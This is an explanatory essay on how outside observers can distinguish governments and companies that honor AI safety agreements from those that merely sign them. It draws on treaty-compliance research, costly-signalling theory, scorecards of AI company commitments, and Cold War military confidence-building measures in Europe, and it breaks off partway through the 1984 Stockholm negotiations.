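# Observable actions that separate signing an AI agreement from honoring it

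## What a signature on an AI agreement tells an observer

An AI safety agreement is a promise by governments or companies about how they will build, test or use artificial intelligence. Such promises have multiplied since 2023. Most are easy to sign, and about as easy for a party that means to ignore them as for one that means to keep them. To tell which kind of party they are dealing with, outsiders have to watch whether it later reports how much computing power it uses, lets others test its models, gives notice of new systems and accidents, or holds back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. States faced much the same problem in Cold War Europe, where from 1975 onward they agreed on rules to make military activity visible to one another, and often evaded them.

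### Four kinds of agreement

A treaty generally binds a state under international law only after the state ratifies it, which is a later step than signing. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, which calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). By October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page of the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. According to the European law journal eucrim, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member,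 so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three.

A political commitment between states has no legal force. Governments issue a joint text and rely on embarrassment to hold each other to it. The Bletchley Declaration, from the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, is one such commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts 29 governments behind it. They committed to identifying AI risks of shared concern and building policies around them, which is hard to violate because it is unclear what would count as a violation.

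In the third kind, a legislature legally binds a company to its own commitments. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company chooses much of the content, but it breaks the law if it departs from the framework.

Voluntary company pledges come last. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the pledge in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. No court enforces this promise, and each company decides for itself what "sufficiently" means.

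Nearly all of these texts concern frontier models. The law firm Freshfields reports in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that the summit used the term for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A developer trains such a model by adjusting an enormous set of internal numbers (the weights) until the model performs well on data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Rules often attach duties to models above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Deployment means putting the model to use. It includes both public release and internal deployment, where a developer uses a model for its own work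 and may never offer it to anyone else.

Anyone can notice a public release, but hardly anyone outside the company can detect an internal deployment, and nobody can tell from chatting with a finished model how much compute was used to train it.

### Complying, and complying because one signed

Signing an AI agreement is a single event, but complying with it means continuing to meet its requirements, and a signatory can fail to do so at any time. Compliance also differs from a change in conduct caused by the agreement. A company that has always hired outside experts to attack its models before release can sign a pledge to do so and comply fully without changing anything. Another company might start testing because of the pledge but do only half of what it promised, which would be a substantial change in its conduct but not compliance.

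Political scientists have debated for decades why states mostly comply with the treaties they sign. The best-documented dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than comparable non-signatories to impose such restrictions. She took this as evidence that legal promises constrain governments, because breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation with markets.

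Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in place in 350 of 1,354 country-years (about 26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76%). But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signature. In those years their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of states already bound. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick mostly take it and the healthy mostly don't, you can learn very little about the drug by comparing the two groups afterwards.

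Von Stein's explanation is that the treaty screens for states already disposed to comply. The IMF urged governments to sign once they had removed their restrictions and generally discouraged them from signing earlier. Some of what disposed states to comply, such as a finance minister's real commitment to open markets, isn't recorded in any dataset. When von Stein used a statistical model that allows for such unmeasured causes, the estimated effect of the legal commitment fell to 13 percentage points for states in their first year without restrictions and to almost nothing after that. She estimated that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard method had attributed to the treaty.

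Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the same journal. Part of the reply is conceptual. If a promise is costly to break, then governments that expect to break it will tend not to make it, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. Finding one effect does not rule out the other. They also read the early clean-up differently: a government that fears for its reputation has good reason to get its house in order before it signs, and that would be an effect of the treaty too. (Von Stein had anticipated this. She pointed out that restrictions crept back up a couple of years after signature, which is odd behavior for a government guarding its good name.)

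The other part is statistical and serious. Simmons and Hopkins showed that von Stein's model contained a variable that almost perfectly predicted the outcome the model was supposed to explain, which makes its estimates unreliable even with unlimited data. When they removed the correction for selection but kept her other modeling choices, the estimated effect for states that had restricted payments within the past year rose modestly, from 9.8 points to 13.7. Most of the gap between the two studies came from technical choices such as how to account for the passage of time.

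Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with countries that did not but had looked similar over the preceding four years on some three dozen measures, above all restrictions. In the year after signature, the signers were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a wide margin of error of 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot correct for differences nobody measured. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge this limit and tried to reduce the problem by including signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system.

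Neither side denies the screening. On balance, the reply seems to rebut the claim that the legal promise did almost nothing, but the size of the promise's effect remains quite uncertain.

Screening makes a signature more useful to an observer who only wants to predict conduct, because it keeps out parties that are unlikely to comply. That observer doesn't need to know whether a signatory behaves well because it signed or signed because it was already going to behave well. In the IMF case, Fund staff consulted with each government every year and looked at its actual restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins point to a second barrier, the political work of assembling a coalition for ratification. AI agreements mostly have neither barrier. Nobody inspected a company's testing program before letting it sign in Seoul, and a chief executive can sign without a parliament's approval.

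### When the agreement asks for little

Even a perfect record of compliance may mean less than it appears to. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to a group of scholars it calls the managerial school, who had observed that states usually keep their treaties without much threat of punishment and concluded that punishment is mostly irrelevant. The paper accepts the observation but rejects the conclusion. Its example is a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestra. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about equally few, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her orchestra has switched to easier pieces.

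States tend to choose treaties they can already comply with, so it is useful to ask how deep an agreement is. Downs and colleagues define depth as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done otherwise, and Downs and colleagues concede that their own measures are crude.

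A small model shows why an agreement's depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut holds if each side can threaten two rounds of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer threats, and even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. An agreement that survives without enforcement is therefore likely to be shallow.

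When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would meet its obligations regarding private companies by applying its own AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. If the EU complies on this point, as it probably will, an observer learns that the EU is enforcing a law it already had.

The managerial school is still partly right, despite the criticism. Its members attribute most non-compliance to vague treaty language, unforeseen events, and governments that lack the staff or money to do what they promised. Abram and Antonia Chayes, its leading figures, thought deliberate defiance was the exception. That may be too generous for an agreement that requires its parties to give up a great deal. But honest parties do miss deadlines and misread clauses, so an observer who treats every lapse as cheating will mistake some honest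 parties for cheats.

### Putting numbers on it

The likelihood ratio gives all this a common scale. Take some action, and divide the probability that a complying party would take it by the probability that a cheating party would. Multiply the odds one gave to compliance beforehand by that ratio, and the result is the odds one should give afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability if complying ÷ probability if cheating)

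Suppose an observer thinks a party is equally likely to comply or cheat, and that 95% of compliers and 90% of cheats would sign a given agreement. Compliers are then only 1.06 times as likely to sign as cheats, so a signature raises the observer's belief that the party will comply from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that 80% of compliers and 20% of cheats would take some later action. Compliers are four times as likely to take it, so seeing that action would raise the same 50% belief to 80%. The table adds an IMF-style signature, where a gatekeeper checks conduct before the party signs. All the figures are illustrative.

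| Action | Compliers who take it | Cheats who take it | Ratio | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an agreement open to all | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Signing after a gatekeeper's check | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% | 32% |
| A later action most cheats avoid | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |

A signature on the open agreement is weak evidence of compliance, since 90% of cheats sign too. Recruiting more honest signatories barely helps. Even if every complier signed, a signature could not raise belief that the signatory will comply above 53%. An action is strong evidence of compliance only if cheats tend to avoid it. Refusing to sign shifts belief far more than signing does, because a refuser is twice as likely to be a cheat as a complier.

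An action separates signing an AI agreement from honoring it when the action is worth taking only for a party that complies. Usually the difference comes from what each party must give up to take it, which is the subject of signalling theory. Duties that demand little don't separate the two, because an unscrupulous party will carry them out too.

The result also depends on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who gives a rival only a 20% chance of complying raises that to 50% after seeing the 80/20 action, but only to 21% after seeing the signature. Two such actions would take an observer who starts at 50% to 94%, but only if they are independent, meaning that a cheat who manages the first doesn't find the second any easier. If one team of lawyers can fake both, the second adds little evidence.

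### What the scorecards found

There are no real figures for how often AI companies that honor agreements, or those that cheat, take particular actions, because nobody has a list of which companies are which. Researchers have instead scored companies on their observable actions. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether a company tests its models internally by attacking them ("red-teaming") and whether it reports their limitations. They scored all sixteen companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two authors scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

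The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had had only five months. All of the companies had signed, so an observer could not have inferred these differences from their signatures.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, which a thief could copy and run. The average was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The discrepancy comes from Palantir, which is among the companies scoring zero in the text but has full marks in the score table. Companies did best on marking AI-made audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them don't make models that generate either and got their points for that reason.

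The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Every company reported what its models can do, but any company would do that as advertising, with or without a commitment. Every company also got credit for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because all sixteen had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Sharing this information looks most like something a company would avoid if it didn't intend to honor its commitments. Its rarity alone does not prove this, because a smaller company with weaker models may never have had the chance to sign such an agreement.

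A high score is evidence that a company disclosed what it did, but does not establish that it kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven and published nothing. For the security of model weights, publishing nothing may even be prudent. Scores can also overstate compliance, because Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside tests, and gave credit for a helpful step even where the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got its point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Companies judge themselves even more generously. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws as proof that it had kept one commitment, but did not specify that the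 rewards covered flaws in its AI systems.

The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is the same problem von Stein raised about states.

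The Seoul pledge gave outsiders something firmer to check, because its signatories agreed to publish a policy for handling severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one component of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted four more companies that had joined the pledge and twelve developers with a published policy. Meta is one of the twelve, but The Midas Project judged that Meta's policy did not do everything the company had promised.

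Publishing a policy takes little effort, so even a company that plans to ignore its policy can publish one. If 90% of companies that comply and 60% of those that cheat would publish by the deadline, an observer who starts out 50% confident that a company will comply should move to 60% if it publishes on time and 20% if it doesn't. Missing the deadline is therefore stronger evidence than meeting it, unless the company was merely short of staff, which is hard to believe of one that can afford to train a frontier model.

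## What makes an action costly and hard to fake

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked by outsiders. A company's announcement that it is committed to safety is usually an example. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists common interest among five reasons to believe someone who is trying to change your mind. If a developer and a regulator both want to avoid a false alarm, the regulator can probably believe the developer when it says that tonight's odd network traffic is only a drill. But a promise to comply may come from someone who gains by lying. Another of Little's reasons matters more in that case, namely that some messages are easier to send for those who have good news to report.

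The political scientist Robert Jervis drew an early version of this distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which separated signals, which an actor can send with little effort, from indices, which observers believe because the actor cannot easily manipulate them. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, an appreciation from 2000, treats the pair as what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. Indices match costly signals only loosely, because a party sends a costly signal on purpose to be believed, whereas an index gives information whether or not anyone meant it to. For example, a data centre's electricity use is an index of how much computing goes on inside, even if the owner would prefer to keep that secret. Indices can also lose their value, since an owner who learns that outsiders are watching the electricity supply has a reason to split a large job across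 several sites. Jervis studied this kind of manipulation too.

A costly signal is a statement or action that imposes a loss on the sender, either immediately or if the sender later breaks its word. The loss is meant to deter senders who don't mean it, but often it doesn't. Much depends on when the loss occurs and whether the sender can avoid it.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader might convince a rival that a threat or commitment is serious. The first is sinking costs, which means spending something now that cannot be recovered, whatever happens next. The second is tying hands, which means taking a step that will hurt the leader only if they back down. The usual example is a public vow, because voters may punish a leader who abandons it (political scientists call this punishment "audience costs"). In Fearon's model,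 leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon concedes that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case, and leaves the discrepancy as a puzzle.

Sinking costs can only reveal what a party already wants to do, while tying hands can also change what it will want to do later, because breaking its word would now hurt it more. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a long-standing confusion between signalling and commitment. In the IMF dispute, von Stein disagreed with Simmons and Hopkins over much the same distinction.

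Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when a party incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size. These two distinctions allow four combinations. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), Quek identified the two that Fearon had not named and called them installment costs and reducible costs. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

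| Kind of cost | When the party pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Military example | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Mobilising troops | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the party pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat | A public commitment to test models |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
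| Reducible | Now | Yes, the party recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Most real actions are costly in more than one way. Mobilising troops costs money immediately and makes a public retreat more embarrassing. A government that builds an AI testing centre spends money on the building that it can't recover, takes on years of salaries, and makes it somewhat harder to back out by announcing the project.

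Quek's example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Quek puts the special infrastructure at $384 million and the upkeep of one base at roughly $260 million a year, so upkeep soon becomes the larger part of the signal. Unlike sunk costs, installments can be stopped. A developer that promises ten years of independent chip audits can cancel them in the second year, so observers will discount the promise. Quek's remedy is to back such a promise with something that ties the developer's hands, such as a contract with a penalty for cancelling.

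Bomb shelters cost money now and make a war less terrible later, so a state that has built them has more reason to carry out a threat to fight. Quek uses this to explain something about the Berlin crisis of 1961 that had puzzled Jervis. Kennedy's gestures were cheap and barely improved the American military position, so by the logic of sunk costs Moscow should have ignored them. But they included civil defence and fallout shelters, which would have made it less harmful for the United States to carry out its threat. In the Cuban crisis a year later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The report was among the last pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received before he decided to propose a settlement.

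To show restraint, a party to an AI agreement needs to spend money on something that pays off only if it keeps its word. CSET's example of interpretable models doesn't obviously qualify, because a developer that understands its models better can fix and sell them more easily, and so recovers its investment whether or not it honors any agreement. A refundable deposit that the developer forfeits if it breaches the agreement would come closer.

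Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country, X, that threatened war over territory. Each participant learned of one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. For reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. For the other three, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than no cost. A cost of 10 raised the average rating for sunk costs (from 3.42 at zero to 4.27) and tied hands (from 4.45 to 4.91), but the increase for installment costs was too small to tell from chance. Quek concludes that low costs add credibility only if they are reducible.

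That conclusion needs caution. When the cost was zero, all four descriptions amounted to the same costless threat, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone moved people more than most of the costs did. Reducible costs started with the lowest rating, and at the highest cost they were rated almost the same as tied hands. The experiment also measured what readers believed, which may differ from what senders later do. In an earlier set of games (2016), Quek found that players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried real information, but their opponents were equally likely to give way with or without it.

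### When a cost separates compliers from cheats

An action separates a complier from a cheat if it meets two conditions:

cost to the complier < what the complier gains from the observer's trust

cost to the cheat > what the cheat gains from the observer's trust

The table compares four actions, assuming that trust is worth 10 to the complier and 15 to the cheat. The cheat may well value trust more because a party that others trust can break the rules undisturbed.

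| Action | Cost to complier | Complier's net gain | Cost to cheat | Cheat's net gain | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free signature | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 | Both |
| A sunk cost of 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | Both |
| A sunk cost of 12 | 12 | −2 | 12 | 3 | Only the cheat |
| An inspection | 4 | 6 | 19 | −4 | Only the complier |

At a price of 8, both parties pay, so the observer can't tell them apart. At 12, only the cheat pays, so an observer who trusts whoever pays would trust the wrong party. Above 15, nobody pays. As long as the cheat values trust more than the complier does, there is no price, if it is the same for both, that only the complier will pay.

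The inspection costs each party 4 in staff time and disruption. It also gives the cheat a 50% chance of exposure, which would cost it 30 in total. That adds an expected cost of 15, bringing the cheat's total to 19. The complier has nothing to expose, so its cost stays at 4. Of the three costly actions, the inspection costs an honest party the least and is the only one that separates the complier from the cheat.

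The inspection has little margin for error, however. If the chance of exposure fell below about 37%, the cheat would accept it. If inspectors wrongly accused more than one complier in five, and a wrongly accused complier also lost 30, a complier's expected loss would exceed 10 and honest parties would refuse as well. Real cheats also differ in how much they want trust and how much exposure would hurt them, so even a good inspection will usually deter only most of them. The likelihood ratio measures how much an observer can then conclude.

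By this standard, CSET's examples compare differently than they do by cost alone. A testing facility costs about the same whoever builds it, and a cheat can use it to improve its products. Tracking chips may cost far less, but only a company that has diverted chips to forbidden work has to falsify the records or explain the gap.

Expense alone is therefore weak evidence of intent to comply, though it can be stronger when the complier has more to gain than the cheat. Suppose one developer means to keep an agreement for ten years and values being trusted at 2 a year, or 20 in all. Another means to cheat, expects to be caught after two years, and values being trusted at 5 a year, or 10 in all. A sunk cost of 12 now would deter only the cheat. An expensive action can also separate parties if one of them finds it harder to perform. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, a degree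 teaches nothing useful on the job, but employers can still take it as evidence of ability because able students find it easier to earn.

Technology can erode that second kind of difference. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a paper in *Management Science*, applies Spence's idea to job applications and start-up pitches, which used to take knowledge and effort to write well. In its experiments, employers and investors generally judged candidates less accurately when the candidates could use ChatGPT, although in some settings they judged more accurately. AI probably weakens safety reports as evidence in the same way. A detailed two-hundred-page report used to show at least that a company employed people who understood the subject well enough to write it.

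In real cases, an observer has to guess all these numbers. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries. For example, a ministry that greatly fears a public scandal may overestimate how much a private firm fears one.

### Reassuring rivals about powerful AI

The most important guess is how much a cheat stands to gain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case in which rivals of the United States come to believe that it will soon have AI systems powerful enough to let it impose its will on everyone else indefinitely. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest aren't certain it is possible, but rivals might fear it anyway and decide to attack first. The paper asks what the United States could do to convince them that it would not use its advantage to threaten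 their survival.

In the model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state itself knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to go to war. If the rival holds off, the state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Sunk costs fail completely as a signal of restraint here. To avoid the war, a restrained state will accept a sunk cost as large as its losses from the war would be. An aggressive state will accept that much plus what it expects to gain by dominating the rival. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state bears them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

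Patell and Guest rank reducible costs higher. Their main proposal is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. For example, the United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it turned on its rivals, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

In the model, the escrow works by changing how an aggressive state behaves after it hands over the deposit. If the deposit is worth at least as much as the state expects to gain from domination, the state does better by holding back, so its rival doesn't need to know whether it is aggressive. The rival generally can't learn this from the deposit, because both aggressive and non-aggressive states will hand it over. The exception is an aggressive state that would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

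In theory, tying hands works in much the same way, but Patell and Guest prefer the deposit for practical reasons. Breaking a promise damages a government's reputation only if somebody punishes it for doing so. American voters may not mind that their government deceived an adversary, especially if they profit from it, and other states may be too weak by then to retaliate.

This is one form of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty has to matter when a state is tempted to break the agreement, and by then AI may have made the state too rich and strong to care. Deposits have the same problem. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country once powerful AI has transformed its economy, and that country might take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such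 as treasured historical artefacts. They also point out that if the host can destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack, the United States would have to strike two targets at once.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, so even a convincing signal of its present intentions doesn't remove the risk to its rival. A sincere government can lose an election, or its leaders can change their minds as domination comes within reach. In the model, the rival holds off on war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from a war divided by the harm it would suffer from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as a war, it can tolerate at most a 10% chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive.

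Patell and Guest present the escrow as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today. They are more hopeful about milder measures where rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. A rival with these doubts may need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

Patell and Guest consider how a state can reassure its rivals about how it would use its own power. Compliance with an agreement is in some ways an easier problem. An agreement can specify particular conduct, such as reporting a training run, so observers don't have to predict what a government will want in ten years. The gains from cheating are usually smaller too. Customers, regulators and courts can still punish a company the year after it hides a training run. Ordinary fines and loss of reputation can therefore deter cheating more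 effectively than they do in Patell and Guest's model.

Compliance is harder in one respect, though, because a party might break an AI agreement without anyone noticing, while nobody could overlook an attempt to dominate another country. Suppose a party would gain 15 more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. If others always discover a breach, a deposit of a little over 15 is enough to deter it. If they discover only half of all breaches, the deposit has to exceed 30, and if they discover one in ten, it has to exceed 150. A deposit can therefore make up for poor detection only if it is so large that few honest parties would accept it.

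The power shift and type shift problems both carry over in a milder form. A fixed fine matters less to a company as it grows, unlike a fine set as a share of revenue. A new chief executive, a new owner or a shortage of money may change how much a company cares about an old promise. Evidence of good intentions therefore goes out of date, so an observer should give more weight to actions that a party has to keep repeating, or cannot easily undo, than to a single gesture at signing.

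### Five tests for judging an action

Shortly before the November 2024 US election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a demanding standard for all such evidence in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe through accident or lax security, and that its statements about risks and uses are accurate and complete. They should also be confident that it isn't planning harm, and that others would see any change of plan early enough to respond. Brundage judged that no pre-release test of a company's models had come near this standard.

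Few single actions could meet all of that. But an observer can ask five questions about any action, based on the separating condition and the difficulties that Brundage and Patell and Guest describe.

1. Does it cost a cheat more than it costs a complier? The price of the action doesn't settle this. The observer has to ask what a cheat in particular would lose by taking it, whether through exposure, a forfeited deposit or having to give up the forbidden work. If the answer is nothing, the action is weak evidence however much it cost, unless there is some reason to think that cheats value trust less.

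2. Can others check it? A company may say that it has spent a fortune on safety, and the claim is still cheap talk if nobody can see the accounts. Brundage cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests while polluting far more on the road, as a reminder that companies can cheat inspectors even on a fairly narrow technology. An AI developer might do something similar by choosing which model to show to its auditors. Observers also have to understand what they are looking at, and CSET warns that officials may misread a signal if they cannot judge the technology behind it.

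3. Does it come in time to act on? If a developer reports a dangerous model a week after publishing its weights, the report may be perfectly honest, but nobody can recall the copies. Late evidence can still help others decide whether to trust the developer next time. It cannot stop the present harm, and a cheat that expects to have finished before the evidence arrives has less to fear from it.

4. Does it reach undeclared activity? Patell and Guest observe that rivals would need to verify two things, that the AI systems they know of are harmless and that there are no powerful systems they don't know of. The second is harder. In the worked example, a cheat that moves its forbidden work to a secret site reduces the chance of exposure from 50% to almost nothing. The inspection then costs the cheat 4, the same as it costs the complier, and no longer separates them. Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers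 anywhere in the world who report a hidden data centre or a developer that deceives its auditors, so that a secret site would carry a risk of exposure too.

5. Can an honest party afford the disclosure? The complier in the worked example comes out 6 ahead after the inspection. If the inspectors' visit also gave competitors a trade secret worth 7, the complier would refuse, the cheat would refuse too, and the observer could not tell one refusal from the other. The conflict between transparency and security limits every kind of check, but it is not always fatal. Inspectors visit chemical factories routinely under rules that protect commercial secrets. For AI, Brundage suggests neutral auditors who confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence behind it, and laws that require every company to disclose the same information, so that none loses ground by going first. Under such a law the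 mere act of disclosing says little about a company's intentions, since cheats have to do it as well, and an observer has to look at what each company discloses and at which ones refuse.

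## Notification, observation and inspection in Europe, 1975 to 2011

An army preparing to invade its neighbor has to move troops, fuel and ammunition toward the border, and the neighbor can usually see some of this. A large exercise requires the same movements, so it makes a good disguise. During the Cold War, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact both held exercises with tens of thousands of troops, and each worried that the other might turn one into a surprise attack. In an article for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, traces the first European rules on exercises to this fear.

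An exercise can also intimidate a neighbor even if no attack follows. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979, now declassified) identifies the two main sources of instability in Europe as Soviet military pressure on other European states and uncertainty about what Soviet forces were doing. *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* (Kosaka, 2026) points out that a duty to announce exercises in advance also makes it harder for Moscow to stage a quick show of force against a restless ally.

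The rules that followed are called confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). They make military activity more visible or predictable but mostly don't restrict it. An aggressor could announce an exercise, hold it, and attack from it. But it would have told its neighbors the number of troops, the place and the end date, which they could compare with what they saw. An aggressor that announced nothing would risk someone noticing its army in the field.

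### Helsinki: three weeks' notice and goodwill

The United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment rather than a treaty, on 1 August 1975. Under its central military rule, a state would notify all the others at least 21 days before any exercise of more than 25,000 troops. The notice would give the exercise's purpose, area and approximate dates, the states taking part, and the type and strength of the forces. A state that arranged an exercise less than 21 days ahead had to give notice as early as it could.

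Nearly everything else was optional. States could give notice of smaller exercises or of large troop movements. The host of an exercise decided whether to invite observers, whom to invite and what to show them. The Soviet Union had to give notice only of exercises within 250 km of its frontier with another European participant, and Moscow lay well outside that strip.

According to NATO's study, over the next three and a half years NATO members held thirteen exercises above the threshold and Warsaw Pact members held nine, and all of them were notified. This is limited evidence of good faith, because exercises of that size are hard to hide from satellites and radio listeners, and a state that intended to cheat would probably have notified them anyway. NATO had deliberately sought rules like this one, which it could confirm were being followed without elaborate verification.

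The two blocs differed more in what they did voluntarily. NATO members announced fifteen smaller exercises. The Warsaw Pact announced two, both Hungarian, one a day in advance and the other on the day itself. NATO invited observers to nine of its thirteen large exercises and the Warsaw Pact to five of its nine, a difference too small to mean much with so few cases.

Observers at Warsaw Pact exercises often had only a few hours on site. According to NATO, they got poor briefings, could not move around freely, and watched "demonstrations rather than true exercise activity". NATO members gave observers detailed briefings, contact with troops, binoculars and sometimes cameras. NATO was judging its rival, but neutral states, particularly Switzerland, made the same criticism at a review conference in Belgrade in 1977–78. East Germany and Poland complained that, for exercises in West Germany, NATO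 invited only representatives already accredited in Bonn.

The Warsaw Pact's secrecy about its exercises is weak evidence that it was planning an attack, because the Soviet military was secretive about almost everything. Pact members kept to the letter of the rules, and in September 1978 the Soviet Union even announced an exercise in the Caucasus that fell outside the agreed area. NATO's democracies also had less to lose by being open, since their newspapers would probably have reported a large exercise anyway.

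Romania shows that a state's speeches may reveal little about its conduct. It argued for stronger confidence-building measures at successive meetings, with more enthusiasm than any other Warsaw Pact member. Yet by early 1979 it had not given notice of any exercise or accepted an invitation to observe another state's. It may have held none large enough to require notice, but it could still have sent observers.

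From 1975 to 1986, according to Richter, states gave notice of 72 large exercises, and observers attended 47 of them. States also announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19. Richter calls this implementation limited and selective, and blames it partly on the worsening of East–West relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland.

### Stockholm: a duty to invite and no right to refuse

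In January 1984 the same 35 states began negotiating stronger rules in Stockholm. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a treaty renouncing the use of force, a promise that a state planning to attack could make almost as easily as any other state. NATO wanted more notice, more information and on-site inspection. Kosaka traces this division to the 1950s, when the West proposed transparency and the East proposed declarations and legal restraints.

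The Western position also reflected self-interest, and each side preferred rules that would burden the other more. NATO had made sure its earlier proposals would not interfere with its own exercises for bringing reinforcements to Europe. The Soviet Union had proposed in Belgrade to ban exercises above 50,000 or 60,000 troops. NATO presumed in its study that Moscow liked this idea because only Western countries held exercises that large.

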